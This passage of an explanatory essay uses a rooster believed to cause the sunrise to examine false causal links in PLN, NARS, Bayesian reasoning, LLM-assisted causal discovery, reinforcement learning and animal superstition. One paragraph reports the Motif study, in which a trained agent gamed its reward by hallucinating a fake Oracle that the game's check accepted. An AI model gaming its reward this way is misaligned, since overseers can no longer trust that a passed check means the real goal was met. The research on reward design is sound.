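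Even 990 may be generous, since Goertzel and colleagues say that they set the 0.99 arbitrarily. In a later comparison of reasoning systems, Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, approximated the confidence of a conclusion by multiplying the confidences of its premises. Three premises at 0.99 then give a conclusion at 0.97, which is worth only 327 observations. The table shows both versions:

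| Dawns observed | Confidence from counting | Merged strength, background worth 990 | Merged strength, background worth 327 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.750 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.909 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 365 | 0.973 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 990 | 0.990 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3,650 | 0.997 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 10,950 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The reasoner therefore doubts at first that the rooster causes the sunrise, but comes to believe it after enough dawns. Changing k only changes how long this takes. With the book's value of 0.99, the merged strength reaches a half after 99 dawns if k is 1, and after 27 years if k is 100.

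The belief shouldn't develop this way, because more mornings of habitual crowing can't show whether the crow has any effect. A Bayesian calculation weighs an observation by how much better one hypothesis predicts it than another, so these mornings would leave the causal belief unchanged. The average counts every observation that involves a crow and a sunrise as evidence for the link, whether or not it is relevant.

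Goertzel and colleagues would reply that a real system has many facts that count against the rooster. Ten separate bodies of evidence worth 990 observations each would postpone the halfway point to about 27 years. But facts about small forces and large objects mostly come from the same experience of pushing and lifting things. PLN allows for such overlap when it adds up the counts:

n = n₁ + n₂ − o × min(n₁, n₂)

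Here o is 0 if the two bodies of evidence are separate and 1 if they are completely redundant. Ten completely redundant facts of equal weight count no more than one.

A fixed stock of facts can only delay the outcome. To prevent it, the background evidence would have to keep growing along with the dawns. If it gained ten observations for each new dawn, the merged strength would settle at 1/11, or about 0.09. A reasoner in a busy workshop might gather evidence that fast, but the strength it gave the rooster link would then depend on how often it happened to push heavy furniture.

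### One number for two questions

The merger also weakens the farmer's correct forecast that daylight follows the rooster's usual crow. After 100 dawns, PLN would lower that forecast's strength from 1 to 0.09, and the reasoner would predict another hour of darkness after that crow.

For planning, the right figure is 1/24, the probability that the sun rises within an hour of a crow at a random time. The merged strength passes 1/24 around the 43rd dawn and keeps rising, reaching 0.5 at 990 dawns. That value is wrong for both forecasting and planning.

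The trouble comes from the statement that small forces don't move large objects, which is taken to mean that the link from small forces to moving large objects has a strength of 0. Under PLN's definition of a predictive implication, that strength can't be 0. A cough at a random hour has a 1 in 24 chance of coming within an hour before sunrise, so the sun alone gives the link a strength of about 0.04. For crows in the farmer's record, the strength is 1. A strength of 0 is right only if the statement means that small forces don't *cause* large objects to move. In that case the conclusion is also about causation, and averaging it with a count of dawns mixes a causal estimate with a predictive one.

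Even on the causal reading, the rule has exceptions. Pressing a garage door button applies a small force, and the door is a large object, so the same three steps would give the link from button to door a strength of 0 with a confidence of 0.99. Suppose someone presses the button 100 times, at moments chosen by coin flip, and the door opens after every press and at no other time. The merged strength is 0.09, the same as for the crow after 100 dawns. The rule gives the presses and the dawns equal weight, even though only the presses are an experiment.

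A reasoner could avoid both faults by storing two links. One would record how often sunrise follows habitual crowing, and background knowledge about forces would not change it. The other would store the estimated effect of choosing to crow, and only experiments and knowledge of mechanisms would change it. The gardener's students seem to have made a similar distinction.

PLN already has some of what it would need to detect a false link and test it. Goertzel and colleagues recommend keeping extensional and intensional estimates separate where possible, and they treat a contrast between the two as a warning sign of a spurious cause. Averaging the estimates removes that sign. If the system kept both, it could forecast from the extensional estimate and treat the disagreement as a reason to test the link, for example by triggering a rooster's crow at one in the morning.

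PLN can also restrict a statement to a context. In the hour before dawn, the link from crow to sunrise would keep its strength of 1. At one in the morning, when the reasoner has never heard a crow, it would estimate the link's strength from background knowledge. The reasoner could then still use a crow before dawn to predict sunrise, and the rooster would stop crowing in the middle of the night, though it might still crow needlessly at dawn.

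Goertzel and colleagues present the rooster example as an illustration and don't report running it. Their fetch experiment shows that PLN can build a plan from predictive implications, but it doesn't test whether background knowledge keeps out false ones.

### Learning from failed anticipations

PLN began as a collaboration with Pei Wang, the creator of the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). Statements in NARS also carry two numbers, here called frequency and confidence, but Wang deliberately didn't base them on probability theory. The frequency is the positive evidence divided by the total evidence, and the confidence is again n/(n + k), where k is usually 1.

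*A Brain-Inspired Sequence Learning Model based on a Logic* (Xu, 2023) gives the rule by which NARS forms a link from two events. If the system observes a crow and then a sunrise, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the link gains 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of positive evidence. After one morning, the link has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. After 30 such mornings, its confidence is about 0.96.

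From then on, the system anticipates a sunrise after each crow. If the sunrise doesn't come, the system records its absence as an observation that counts against the link. In the examples in *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026), such an absence has a confidence of only 0.5, so one failure adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 units of negative evidence. After 30 ordinary dawns, a single crow at one in the morning would lower the link's frequency from 1 to 0.98. Lowering it to 0.5 would take 54 such crows.

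A rooster that crows only before sunrise never produces those failures, so the link keeps getting stronger. The two mornings when it didn't crow wouldn't weaken the link either, because only occasions with a crow count as evidence. NARS also has a symmetrical link, predictive equivalence, which loses support when either event occurs without the other. Those two mornings would count against that link, but with 28 successes and 2 failures, its frequency would still be 0.93.

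Background knowledge can enter NARS through revision, much as it does in PLN. Temple University's *Inference Rules*, a set of course notes on NARS, describes revision as a form of averaging. Enough observed dawns can therefore outweigh background knowledge of physics in NARS too.

The rooster argument may not even get that far. In both of Xu's papers, NARS chains two statements with frequencies f₁ and f₂ and confidences c₁ and c₂ by

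f = f₁f₂
c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

If either frequency is 0, the conclusion has a confidence of 0, which in NARS means no evidence. The statement that small forces never move large objects would therefore provide no evidence against the rooster causing the sunrise. A designer could rephrase it positively, as "a small force is followed by no movement of a large object", but the reasoner would still need a rule for deriving "no sunrise" from that.

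Goertzel gives a different formula for the same step in NARS:

c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

This would keep the confidence at 0.97. In his comparison, PLN and NARS often agree on the product of strength and confidence when PLN has little information about how common the things in question are. In the rooster's case, both formulas give a product of zero, which doesn't show whether the link is firmly denied or simply unknown, and the effect of the background knowledge depends on that difference.

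A contradiction in NARS can also spread backwards. Under the heading of credit assignment, the Temple University notes give an example in which a is a kind of b, b is a kind of c, and yet new evidence indicates that a is not a kind of c. The program revised all three statements:

| Statement | Frequency and confidence before | Frequency and confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| a is a kind of b | 1.00, 0.60 | 0.86, 0.64 |
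| b is a kind of c | 1.00, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.48 |
| a is a kind of c | 0.00, 0.80 | 0.05, 0.81 |

The premise with less evidence behind it lost more. This is sensible when the new evidence is sound. But if a false link is the best-supported of the three statements, it weakens the knowledge that should have corrected it. For example, a reasoner that had counted ten thousand dawns might begin to doubt that small forces leave large objects where they are.

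### Avoiding harm that wasn't coming

Xu's 2026 paper examines a false link that arises in planning. An agent can press a button. When a light is on, pain follows 70% of presses. Across all presses, with or without the light, 90% are not followed by pain. The agent's goal is to avoid pain, which NARS programs have often written as the goal of achieving "no pain".

The planner works backwards from its goal, as in the fetch example. Here the goal is to avoid pain, and pressing the button is usually followed by no pain, so pressing becomes a goal too. The agent then presses needlessly when the light is off. It may also press when the light is on, because the general link at 0.9 is stronger than the warning at 0.7. The agent wrongly credits the press with an absence of pain that would have occurred anyway.

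Xu fixes this by separating the pursuit of an event from its avoidance. An event to avoid becomes an anti-goal, and the planner works backwards from it, treating whatever leads to it as an anti-goal too. If pain is an anti-goal and pressing under the light leads to pain, then the agent should also avoid pressing under the light. The harmless presses no longer give the agent any reason to act.

Sometimes an agent does have to act to prevent harm, and Xu requires a comparison before it may draw that conclusion. An action A prevents a result R in condition C only if the agent has learned both of these:

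- in condition C with A, R doesn't follow
- in condition C without A, R does follow

For example, turning on a fan prevents a machine from overheating if the machine overheats in hot weather with the fan off but stays cool with it on.

Xu built a minimal program and ran it on four cases. For the first 80 cycles it tried both pressing and not pressing, and for the next 80 it acted on the goals it had derived:

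| What happens when the light is on | Aim | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing brings food | Get food | Pressed |
| Pressing brings pain | Avoid pain | Didn't press |
| Pain comes unless it presses | Avoid pain | Pressed |
| Food comes unless it presses | Get food | Didn't press |

All four results were as intended. The last two cases needed more learning because the agent had to notice that something it expected had not happened. Xu points to an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which people were also slower to learn to avoid a punishment by acting or to get a reward by holding back. He adds that the two accounts explain this pattern by very different mechanisms.

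The required comparison is the one the rooster needs, between a dawn with a crow and a dawn without one. It is only as reliable as the trials behind it. Xu's program tried both options itself. If it had relied on a record like the one from the deaf farmer's yard, a hidden lamp could have produced the same contrast even if nothing had been prevented.

The rules also require the comparison only when the agent wants to prevent something. To pursue an event, the agent needs only a link from the action to the event, and none of the four cases covers an action that makes no difference. Suppose a rooster knows the hour and has crowed at every dawn of its life. If it wants to bring about the sunrise, it will crow, because the link from crowing to sunrise is enough. But if it wants to avoid a day of darkness, it has no reason to crow. It has never stayed silent at dawn, so it has nothing to compare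 with and can't conclude that crowing prevents the darkness.

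## Prior probabilities and language models as sources of background knowledge

PLN and NARS both count every ordinary dawn as further support for the false claim that the rooster's crow causes the sunrise, so enough dawns can outweigh everything the reasoner knows about physics. Bayes' rule avoids this because an observation changes a belief only if rival explanations give that observation different probabilities.

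### A million to one against the rooster

Take two explanations of the farmer's record. Either crowing causes the sunrise, or the approach of dawn causes both. A farmer who knows some physics might start with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 on the crowing. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = old odds × P(observation | crowing causes sunrise) / P(observation | dawn causes both)

On an ordinary morning the rooster crows and the sun rises. Both explanations predict this equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1,000,000, even after thirty years of such mornings.

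Then the rooster oversleeps and the sun rises anyway. If crowing causes the sunrise, this should hardly ever happen, though another rooster might have crowed out of earshot, so give it a probability of 0.01. If dawn causes both, the sunrise was certain. The fraction is 0.01, and one lazy morning does what thirty years of crowing couldn't:

| Starting odds on crowing | After 10,950 ordinary dawns | After one silent dawn with a sunrise | After two |
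|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 million | 1 to 10 billion |
| 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1 to 10 |

(The last column treats the two silent mornings as independent. If the same unheard rooster could explain both, the second counts for less.)

The Bayesian farmer also avoids PLN's problem of using one number for both forecasting and planning. Both of his explanations predict daylight after the rooster's usual crow, so his forecast stays nearly certain. Only one of them predicts that forcing the rooster to crow at one in the morning will make the sun rise, so he gives that plan about a one-in-a-million chance of working.

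All this depends on considering the right rival explanation. Suppose the farmer never thinks of a common cause and compares the hypothesis that crowing causes dawn only with coincidence, meaning a rooster that crows once a day at a random hour. If the timing is coincidence, the crow falls in the last hour before dawn with probability 1/24, so each dawn that follows a crow in that hour multiplies the odds of the causal hypothesis by 24. Five such dawns multiply them by about 8 million, which turns prior odds of a million to one against into about 8 to 1 in favor. The farmer's knowledge of physics helps partly by making the crow an implausible cause, but mostly by suggesting other explanations for the record.

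### Theories that set the odds for new cases

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, propose that people have general theories about whole domains, and that these theories generate the possible causal explanations of a new case and their prior probabilities. Such a theory covers what kinds of things there are, which kinds can plausibly affect which others, and what form the effect takes, such as whether a cause raises or lowers the chance of its effect and how several causes combine.

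The opening example is Edmond Halley, who noticed in 1695 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had taken similar paths about 76 years apart. Newton's physics allowed for either three comets on parabolas, each passing once, or a single comet returning on an elliptical orbit. The similar paths and regular interval favoured a single comet as the common cause of all three sightings, and Halley correctly predicted that it would return in 1758. Such a small sample was enough because Newton's physics left so few explanations to choose from.

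Griffiths and Tenenbaum argue that a causal graph can't hold knowledge of this kind because it covers only the particular things that appear in it. They compare a theory to a grammar and a graph to a sentence. If the farmer buys a dog that barks before dawn, his graph of roosters won't cover barking, but his theory will, because it applies to sounds and heavy objects in general. Before hearing the dog bark, he can judge that it is very unlikely to raise the sun and likely to move the sheep.

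Learners can also pick up some of these expectations by counting. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues (2011), in *Bayes and blickets*, found that adults and four-year-olds both draw on how common a causal relation is when they judge a new case. But counting alone rarely gives odds as long as a million to one. Suppose a farmer has checked 200 noises and none moved the sun. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, puts the chance that the next noise will move it at 1 in 202. To go much lower, the farmer needs a reason why noises can't move the sun, such as how little energy a rooster's crow carries compared with a turning planet.

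The theory can also be wrong. Griffiths and Tenenbaum accept that a person with a false theory may reason flawlessly from a lot of experience and still reach false conclusions.

### Arrows a program must keep or leave out

Much software for learning causes from data uses background knowledge in a cruder form. The software represents causes as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the user can require or forbid particular arrows.

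The deaf farmer's yard shows how much this can achieve. The PC algorithm, a standard method named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a line between every pair of variables. It erases a line if the two variables become independent when some of the others are held fixed, then works out as many directions as the data allow. In the yard, the crow and the corn are independent once the lamp is held fixed, so the algorithm erases the line between them. Three graphs still fit:

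- crow → lamp → corn
- corn → lamp → crow
- crow ← lamp → corn

The graphs all imply the same pattern of correlations, so observing more mornings won't distinguish them. But the farmer is deaf, so the crow can't make him light the lamp, which rules out the top graph. He scatters the corn after lighting the lamp, which rules out the middle one and leaves only the common cause.

If nobody had recorded the lamp, the user could forbid an arrow in either direction between crow and corn. Neither arrow could then explain the correlation, so a method that allows for unrecorded variables would infer a hidden common cause.

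*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) contrasts such hard constraints with the Bayesian alternative, which gives every graph a prior probability and updates it with data. Forbidding an arrow amounts to giving every graph that contains it a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. This is convenient when the user is right to rule out the arrow, but when the user is wrong, the method can never recover the true graph.

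### Asking a language model

Experts need a long time to write down which things can and can't cause which others. A language model, trained on much of what people have written about causes, can produce such a list in minutes.

In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 correctly identified which variable was the cause in 97% of a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature, using only the variables' names and none of the data.

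*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on causal questions that replace variable names with letters. Each question describes two to six variables, states which are correlated and which become independent when others are held fixed, and asks whether a causal claim follows. A claim follows only if it is true in every causal graph consistent with those facts, so "the lamp causes the corn" would not follow in the yard example if the names were removed. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of valid claims the model identified. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, against 20 for random guessing.

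Training models on examples raised their scores above 90, but much of the improvement depended on the wording. The best model's score fell from 95 to 55 when the researchers rephrased the claims, and to 68 when they replaced the letters with others from the end of the alphabet.

That was the position in 2023, and models have since improved a lot on this test. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tried two models trained to reason at length before answering:

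| Model | One prompt | Guided through four stages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 29 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65 | 80 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66 | 84 |

Each stage is a step of the PC algorithm, with its own prompt. The single prompt also spelled out the algorithm, so these scores measure how well a model follows a known procedure, and some of the gain over GPT-4 may come from the prompt.

Data make a large difference to the newest models too. Alongside the repair task, Chen and colleagues tested how well models answer causal questions about a hidden network of 10 to 30 named variables. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 40% right from the story alone, and 86% to 91% when it could request observations and experiments, depending on how the researchers organised its work. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 58% to between 79% and 90%. These comparisons are approximate because the tests without data used a larger set of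 questions. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never succeeded at the repair task, where it had to decide which questions to ask.

### Remembering the graph or knowing the subject

A language model that names the right arrows in a causal graph might have seen that graph in training. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* by giving a model only the name of a data set and its list of variables. The model reproduced every arrow in three small textbook graphs but scored zero on four graphs that experts had published after its training data ended.

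They then tried several methods on the newer graphs. One asks about every pair of variables separately, as Kıcıman and colleagues did. Another works outwards from the variables that nothing else causes. Here F1 runs from 0 to 1:

| Graph | Best method using data only | Model asked pair by pair | Model working outwards | Best combination of model and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the lungs | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
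| Alzheimer's disease | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Swedish bus delays | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Covid-19 complications | 0.04 | not run | 0.05 | 0.07 |

On a well-known medical graph of similar size to the first three, working outwards had scored 0.93. The last graph has 63 variables, and nothing worked on it.

The combined method gives the model's arrows to the PC algorithm as required arrows. It beat both the model alone and the PC algorithm alone on every graph, though the table slightly overstates its performance because I take the better of two versions each time. The ground truth is also uncertain. Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph, often disagreed, and kept any arrow that two of them had drawn.

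The Alzheimer's scores also show that a link's absence from the model's output is only weak evidence against it. The graph's 11 variables form 55 pairs, and 19 of those have an arrow. The model output 13 arrows, of which 9 were right. It included 9 of the 19 true arrows and only 4 of the 91 false ones, so an arrow's inclusion multiplies the odds that it is true by about 11. But the model missed the other 10 true arrows. Srivastava and colleagues tried forbidding the links it omitted. In a run where the combination had scored 0.62 on this graph, forbidding a quarter of the omitted links lowered the score to 0.58, and forbidding three quarters lowered it to 0.54. For the Swedish buses, forbidding the impossible links that experts had listed raised the score from 0.67 to 0.70.

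A model that recalls a graph poorly may still know about the subject. *DMCD* (2026) renamed all the variables X₁, X₂ and so on, reworded their descriptions and removed the names of the data sets. Its method, which also combines a language model with statistical tests, still scored 0.79 on one environmental data set. The descriptions kept their meaning, so the model could apply what it knew about the subject without recognising the graph. In *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025), however, a simpler method did relatively better on a famous data set than on one that the researchers had reworked themselves, which suggests that recognition helped it.

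Any language model can use general knowledge to reject the idea that a rooster's crow causes the sunrise, because people have written about that example for centuries. A new drug or an unfamiliar machine is a harder case. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the position in its title, which would let a model suggest causal links but never decide whether they are real.

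### Language models as judges of credit

A language model can also judge which step of an episode mattered, but so far this works badly for long records. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language models that have failed at a task, and looks for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Earlier methods found that step about 15% of the time in records of 10 steps, where a blind guess would be right 10% of the time, and almost never found it in records of nearly 100 steps.

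DCFA prompts a model to list suspicious steps and to link one step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then predicts how the task would have ended if the steps had been corrected. This improved accuracy by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods. The rooster's two tests, staying silent and crowing early, check the same two conditions, but here the model predicts the results instead of observing them. A model that already treated crowing as the cause of sunrise would predict that the crow passes both tests. DCFA also requires the correct final answer.

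A reinforcement learner can use such judgements as rewards. In *Motif* (2023), Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of messages from the dungeon game NetHack and pick the more promising one. They trained a reward function on these preferences, then trained an agent on that reward. The agent reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, probably because it was rewarded immediately for events whose benefits come much later.

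When the researchers in the same study added a reward for reaching a character called the Oracle, the agent learned to eat a hallucinogenic monster and wait beside another creature until that creature looked like the Oracle, instead of finding the real one. The game's check accepted this. Neither reward had produced this behavior on its own.

A judge with a false belief does a simpler kind of damage. Suppose it adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the rooster crows at dawn, and the sunrise pays 1 either way. Under the plain policy gradient, the mean change in the rooster's logit used to be zero. Now it is

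p × α(1 − p) × 1.1 − (1 − p) × αp × 1 = 0.1αp(1 − p)

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1. The judge therefore pushes every rooster towards crowing, and further with more mornings, whereas luck pushes different roosters in different directions.

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way round this in 1999. The judge scores situations instead of actions, and the agent's extra reward at each step is

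γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the judge's score. Over an episode, with each step discounted as usual, every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the final situation scores 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. A crow that impresses the judge earns a bonus now and pays it back later, so crowing can't become the best policy through the judge's error alone. Bad scores can still slow the learning down or steer exploration the wrong way.

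Zhang's advice to check such judges against real runs applies widely. Of the 42 methods he audited for assigning credit in language models, 32 were meant to handle steps whose correctness is hard to check directly.

### Semmelweis and the confident doctors

Strong background knowledge can lead a learner to reject true links as firmly as false ones. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics that took in women on alternate days. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the first, and midwives worked in the second. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, later published figures showing that in 1846, 459 of 4,010 mothers died in the first clinic (11.4%) and 105 of 3,754 in the second (2.8%).

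In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his illness resembled childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers. That May he had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. From June to August, 14 of 782 mothers died, compared with about 90 at the previous year's rate. In 1848, 1.3% of mothers died in each of the two clinics.

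Many leading doctors weren't persuaded. They blamed childbed fever on bad air, the season or the patient's constitution, and in their theories an invisible trace on a clean-looking hand could not kill. They reasoned much as the farmer does about small forces and large objects. A language model trained only on the medical books of 1846 would probably have produced the same judgment.

Some of their doubts were reasonable. The fall was far too large to be luck, but Semmelweis had compared one period with another, and something else might have changed in the ward. Deaths in the second clinic fell too, by half. He also didn't publish his full account until 1861. Still, the clinics admitted women on alternate days, which made them a good comparison, and the gap between them closed after the washing began. He later repeated the result at a hospital in Pest, where 8 of 933 mothers died.

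Suppose a result like Vienna's is 20 times as likely if washing works as if it doesn't. A doctor who starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against washing needs three independent results of that strength before he thinks it probably works. One who starts at a million to 1 against needs five, and one who gives it zero probability will never change his mind.

Even doctors who doubted that handwashing would work had reason to try it. About 350 fewer mothers would have died in the first clinic in 1846 if its death rate had matched the second clinic's. A doctor who gave handwashing a one-in-a-thousand chance of closing that gap should still have expected it to save about one life every three years. The drawbacks were sore hands and the expense of some chlorine.

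### Priors that can lose

The answer to Semmelweis's case is to keep using background knowledge but let evidence, especially from interventions, overrule it. Suppose someone makes the rooster crow at one in the morning and the sun is up by two. If crowing doesn't cause sunrise, the most likely explanation is a faulty clock, which has a probability of perhaps 1 in 1,000. The odds that crowing causes sunrise therefore rise about a thousandfold. Three such mornings, with a different clock each time, would change the odds from a million to one against to a thousand to one in favour.

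*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* builds on a method that treats each possible arrow in a causal graph as an assumption open to challenge. The method uses rules about which correlations a graph allows to show the user which piece of background knowledge conflicts with which test result. This is useful when the background knowledge comes from a language model, which can produce causal links that sound plausible but have no support.

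A language model's opinion should also be weighted by its measured accuracy. On the Alzheimer's graph, a model's naming an arrow multiplied the odds that the arrow was correct by about 11. If the same factor held for the farmyard, a model that named an arrow from crow to sunrise would raise the odds of that link by less than a single sunrise without crowing would lower them. The factor comes from one model and one graph, so anyone using a model this way would have to measure it again for their own subject.

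It is less clear that a language model will revise its probabilities when it runs the experiments itself. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and others in which language models chose experiments on genes and molecules. Scrambling the results made little difference to the models' behavior, and classical statistical methods did better than the models. Until that changes, it is safer to get a prior from the model once and update it with a program that applies Bayes' rule.

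## What false links do to agents pursuing goals

A farmer or a program that has put a probability on a causal link still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose an action costs c, and brings a benefit b if the link is real but nothing if it isn't. An agent that gives the link a probability of p expects to gain pb − c by acting, so acting pays when

pb > c

Acting on a link that is probably false can therefore make sense. If a day without sun would be as bad as the effort of crowing 1,000 times, a rooster should crow at dawn as long as it gives the link more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. Among roosters that correctly put the chance at 1 in 500, crowing has no effect for 499 out of 500, but it is still a reasonable decision for all of them.

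### When a superstition pays

Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, worked out when natural selection favours treating two events as cause and effect, and arrived at a similar inequality. In Inside Science's example of their model, a mouse hears a rustle in the grass and assumes a cat made it. If running uses 1 unit of energy and escaping a cat is worth 100, the mouse should run when cats make more than 1 in 100 rustles. If cats make 2 in 100 and the wind makes the rest, the mouse runs from the wind 98 times out of 100 but still gains more than it loses by running.

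Foster and Kokko conclude that selection can favour frequent errors if the occasional correct response brings a large enough benefit. Errors are most common when the link is fairly weak, because acting on a strong link is seldom a mistake and an animal does better to ignore a very weak one.

An animal may respond to events that never signal danger if it can't tell them from events that do. Suppose cats make 5% of the rustles in the grass and none of those in the trees. A mouse that hears both equally often but can't tell them apart faces a 2.5% chance of a cat at each rustle, so it should always run. If the trees rustle nine times as often as the grass, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the mouse should stay where it is, even though a cat will sometimes catch it.

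The mouse only needs the rustle to predict the cat, because running helps whether or not the rustle causes the cat to appear. But the rooster relies on a belief about what its own action causes.

Beck and Forstmeier argued in 2007 that any animal that learns from coincidences needs a standard of proof, much as a statistician needs a significance level. A stricter standard reduces superstitions but makes the animal miss more real causes, so in their view some superstition is an unavoidable by-product of learning.

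*Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* suggests that rain rituals may also have helped early farmers by keeping them planting when they had no control over the weather. But according to the same paper, the advantage of seeing causes everywhere can shrink or reverse in other settings.

The result reverses when p is too high. A rooster that has crowed before dawn all its life may put p, the probability that its crowing causes the dawn, at 0.99. Under the rule, it should then accept any effort or risk up to the equivalent of 990 crows, so it would crow even with a fox in the yard.

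It can also reverse when an agent has many superstitions about the same outcome. Suppose a rooster gives each of 2,000 gestures a 1 in 500 chance of being the one that raises the sun. Each gesture passes the test, since pb is 2 and c is 1. But the probabilities add up to 4, and they can't exceed 1 if only one gesture can be right. Performing them all would cost 2,000 for a benefit of at most 1,000.

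### Wasted steps, neglected causes and sudden failures

The mildest harm is wasted effort, but idle steps can also reduce the value of a plan's reward or make the plan fail. Suppose a plan contains three idle steps. If each step multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.9, those three reduce the value of the final reward to 73% of what it would have been. If the agent won't continue until each step has succeeded, and each idle step fails 5% of the time, 14% of such plans will fail because of steps they didn't need.

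A false link does more damage when it takes the place of a real one. The rule pb > c compares acting with doing nothing, but an agent usually has something better to do than nothing. If the best alternative is worth v, the action pays only when

pb − c > v

Suppose a cure is worth 100 to a patient. A folk remedy costs 1 and has a 10% chance of working, so its expected net value is 9. A tested drug costs 5 and has a 60% chance of working, so its expected net value is 55. If the patient can take only one, choosing the remedy loses 46 on average, even though the remedy's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Blocking then makes the true cause harder to learn.

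The most serious failures come when circumstances change. Suppose a program can choose its actions using either a false cue that is right 99% of the time or a noisy reading of the true cause that is right 90% of the time. After a change, the cue is right only half the time, but the reading is still right 90% of the time. The true cause is the better guide overall if the program spends more than about 18% of its time under the new conditions. No one could tell this from the program's scores before the change, as with the program whose pole fell over once the false cues turned to noise.

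### Why the idle action continues

An agent that acts whenever pb > c may act every time and so never see what happens when it doesn't. The rooster sees the sun rise every day, which is equally expected whether or not its crowing causes the sunrise, so p stays at its initial value.

To see whether the rooster should test its belief, suppose that one silent dawn would settle the question, and that each day's delay multiplies costs by γ. Crowing forever costs c/(1 − γ). Staying silent today costs pb on average. With probability p the link turns out to be real, and the rooster has to crow from tomorrow on, at a cost of cγ/(1 − γ). Silence is therefore better than crowing forever when

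pb < c(1 − pγ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and a small p, the right-hand side is close to 100c. A rooster that considers only today and one that plans ahead will then behave as follows:

| Expected benefit of crowing, pb | Rooster that considers only today | Rooster that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Less than c | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| Between c and about 100c | Crows forever | Stays silent once, then follows the result |
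| More than about 100c | Crows forever | Crows forever |

In the middle row, the rooster keeps its false belief only because it is short-sighted, but in the bottom row even a careful planner keeps it. If p is 1 in 100 and a day without sun is as bad as crowing 20,000 times, the rooster should never take the risk of staying silent, and 99 out of 100 such roosters will crow all their lives because of a false link.

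A short-lived animal has less to gain from finding out whether the link is real. With γ at 0.9, the upper limit falls to about 10c. Noisy outcomes lower it further, because one silent morning is no longer enough to tell and the animal loses more by testing.

Some animal superstitions may come more from missing evidence than from a lack of ability. Inside Science reports that in 1977 the psychologist Peter Killeen tested whether pigeons could tell if an outcome came from their own action or from chance, and that they did as well as people. Killeen thinks too little data, or prior beliefs, can still lead the birds to wrong conclusions.

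People's existing beliefs affect the evidence they collect. In the laboratory study *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, believers in the paranormal tended to gather less balanced evidence and developed stronger causal illusions than nonbelievers.

Unbalanced evidence can't fully explain the illusion, though. *Causal illusion in the core of pseudoscientific beliefs* describes an experiment by Oren Griffiths and others in which a light bulb came on about 60% of the time whether or not the volunteer pressed a switch. The researchers told everyone to press on about half of the trials, so that everyone saw enough trials with and without a press. The more superstitious volunteers still tended to think the switch had more effect on the light than the others did.

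### Agents that do well after every change

If acting on a false link leads to failure when circumstances change, an agent that does well after every change shouldn't be acting on any false links that matter. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, made this idea into a theorem. It rests on five premises:

- A causal graph describes the world correctly, and it includes every common cause, whether or not the agent can observe it.
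- The agent makes one decision, which affects its reward directly but doesn't change anything else that the reward depends on. A weather forecaster is an example.
- The best decision depends on how the world behaves, so at least some changes alter it.
- Any variable may change by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a value or reversing it, and several such changes may occur at random with known probabilities. The agent knows which change, or which mixture of changes, applies.
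- After every such change, the agent's average reward is within δ of the best possible. This shortfall is its regret.

Richens and Everitt prove that anyone who knows what the agent would do after each change can work out the causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences the reward. Both are exact if the agent's regret is zero. If the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missed. The proof covers almost all worlds, except finely tuned ones such as a world in which a cause alters the spread of an outcome but never its average.

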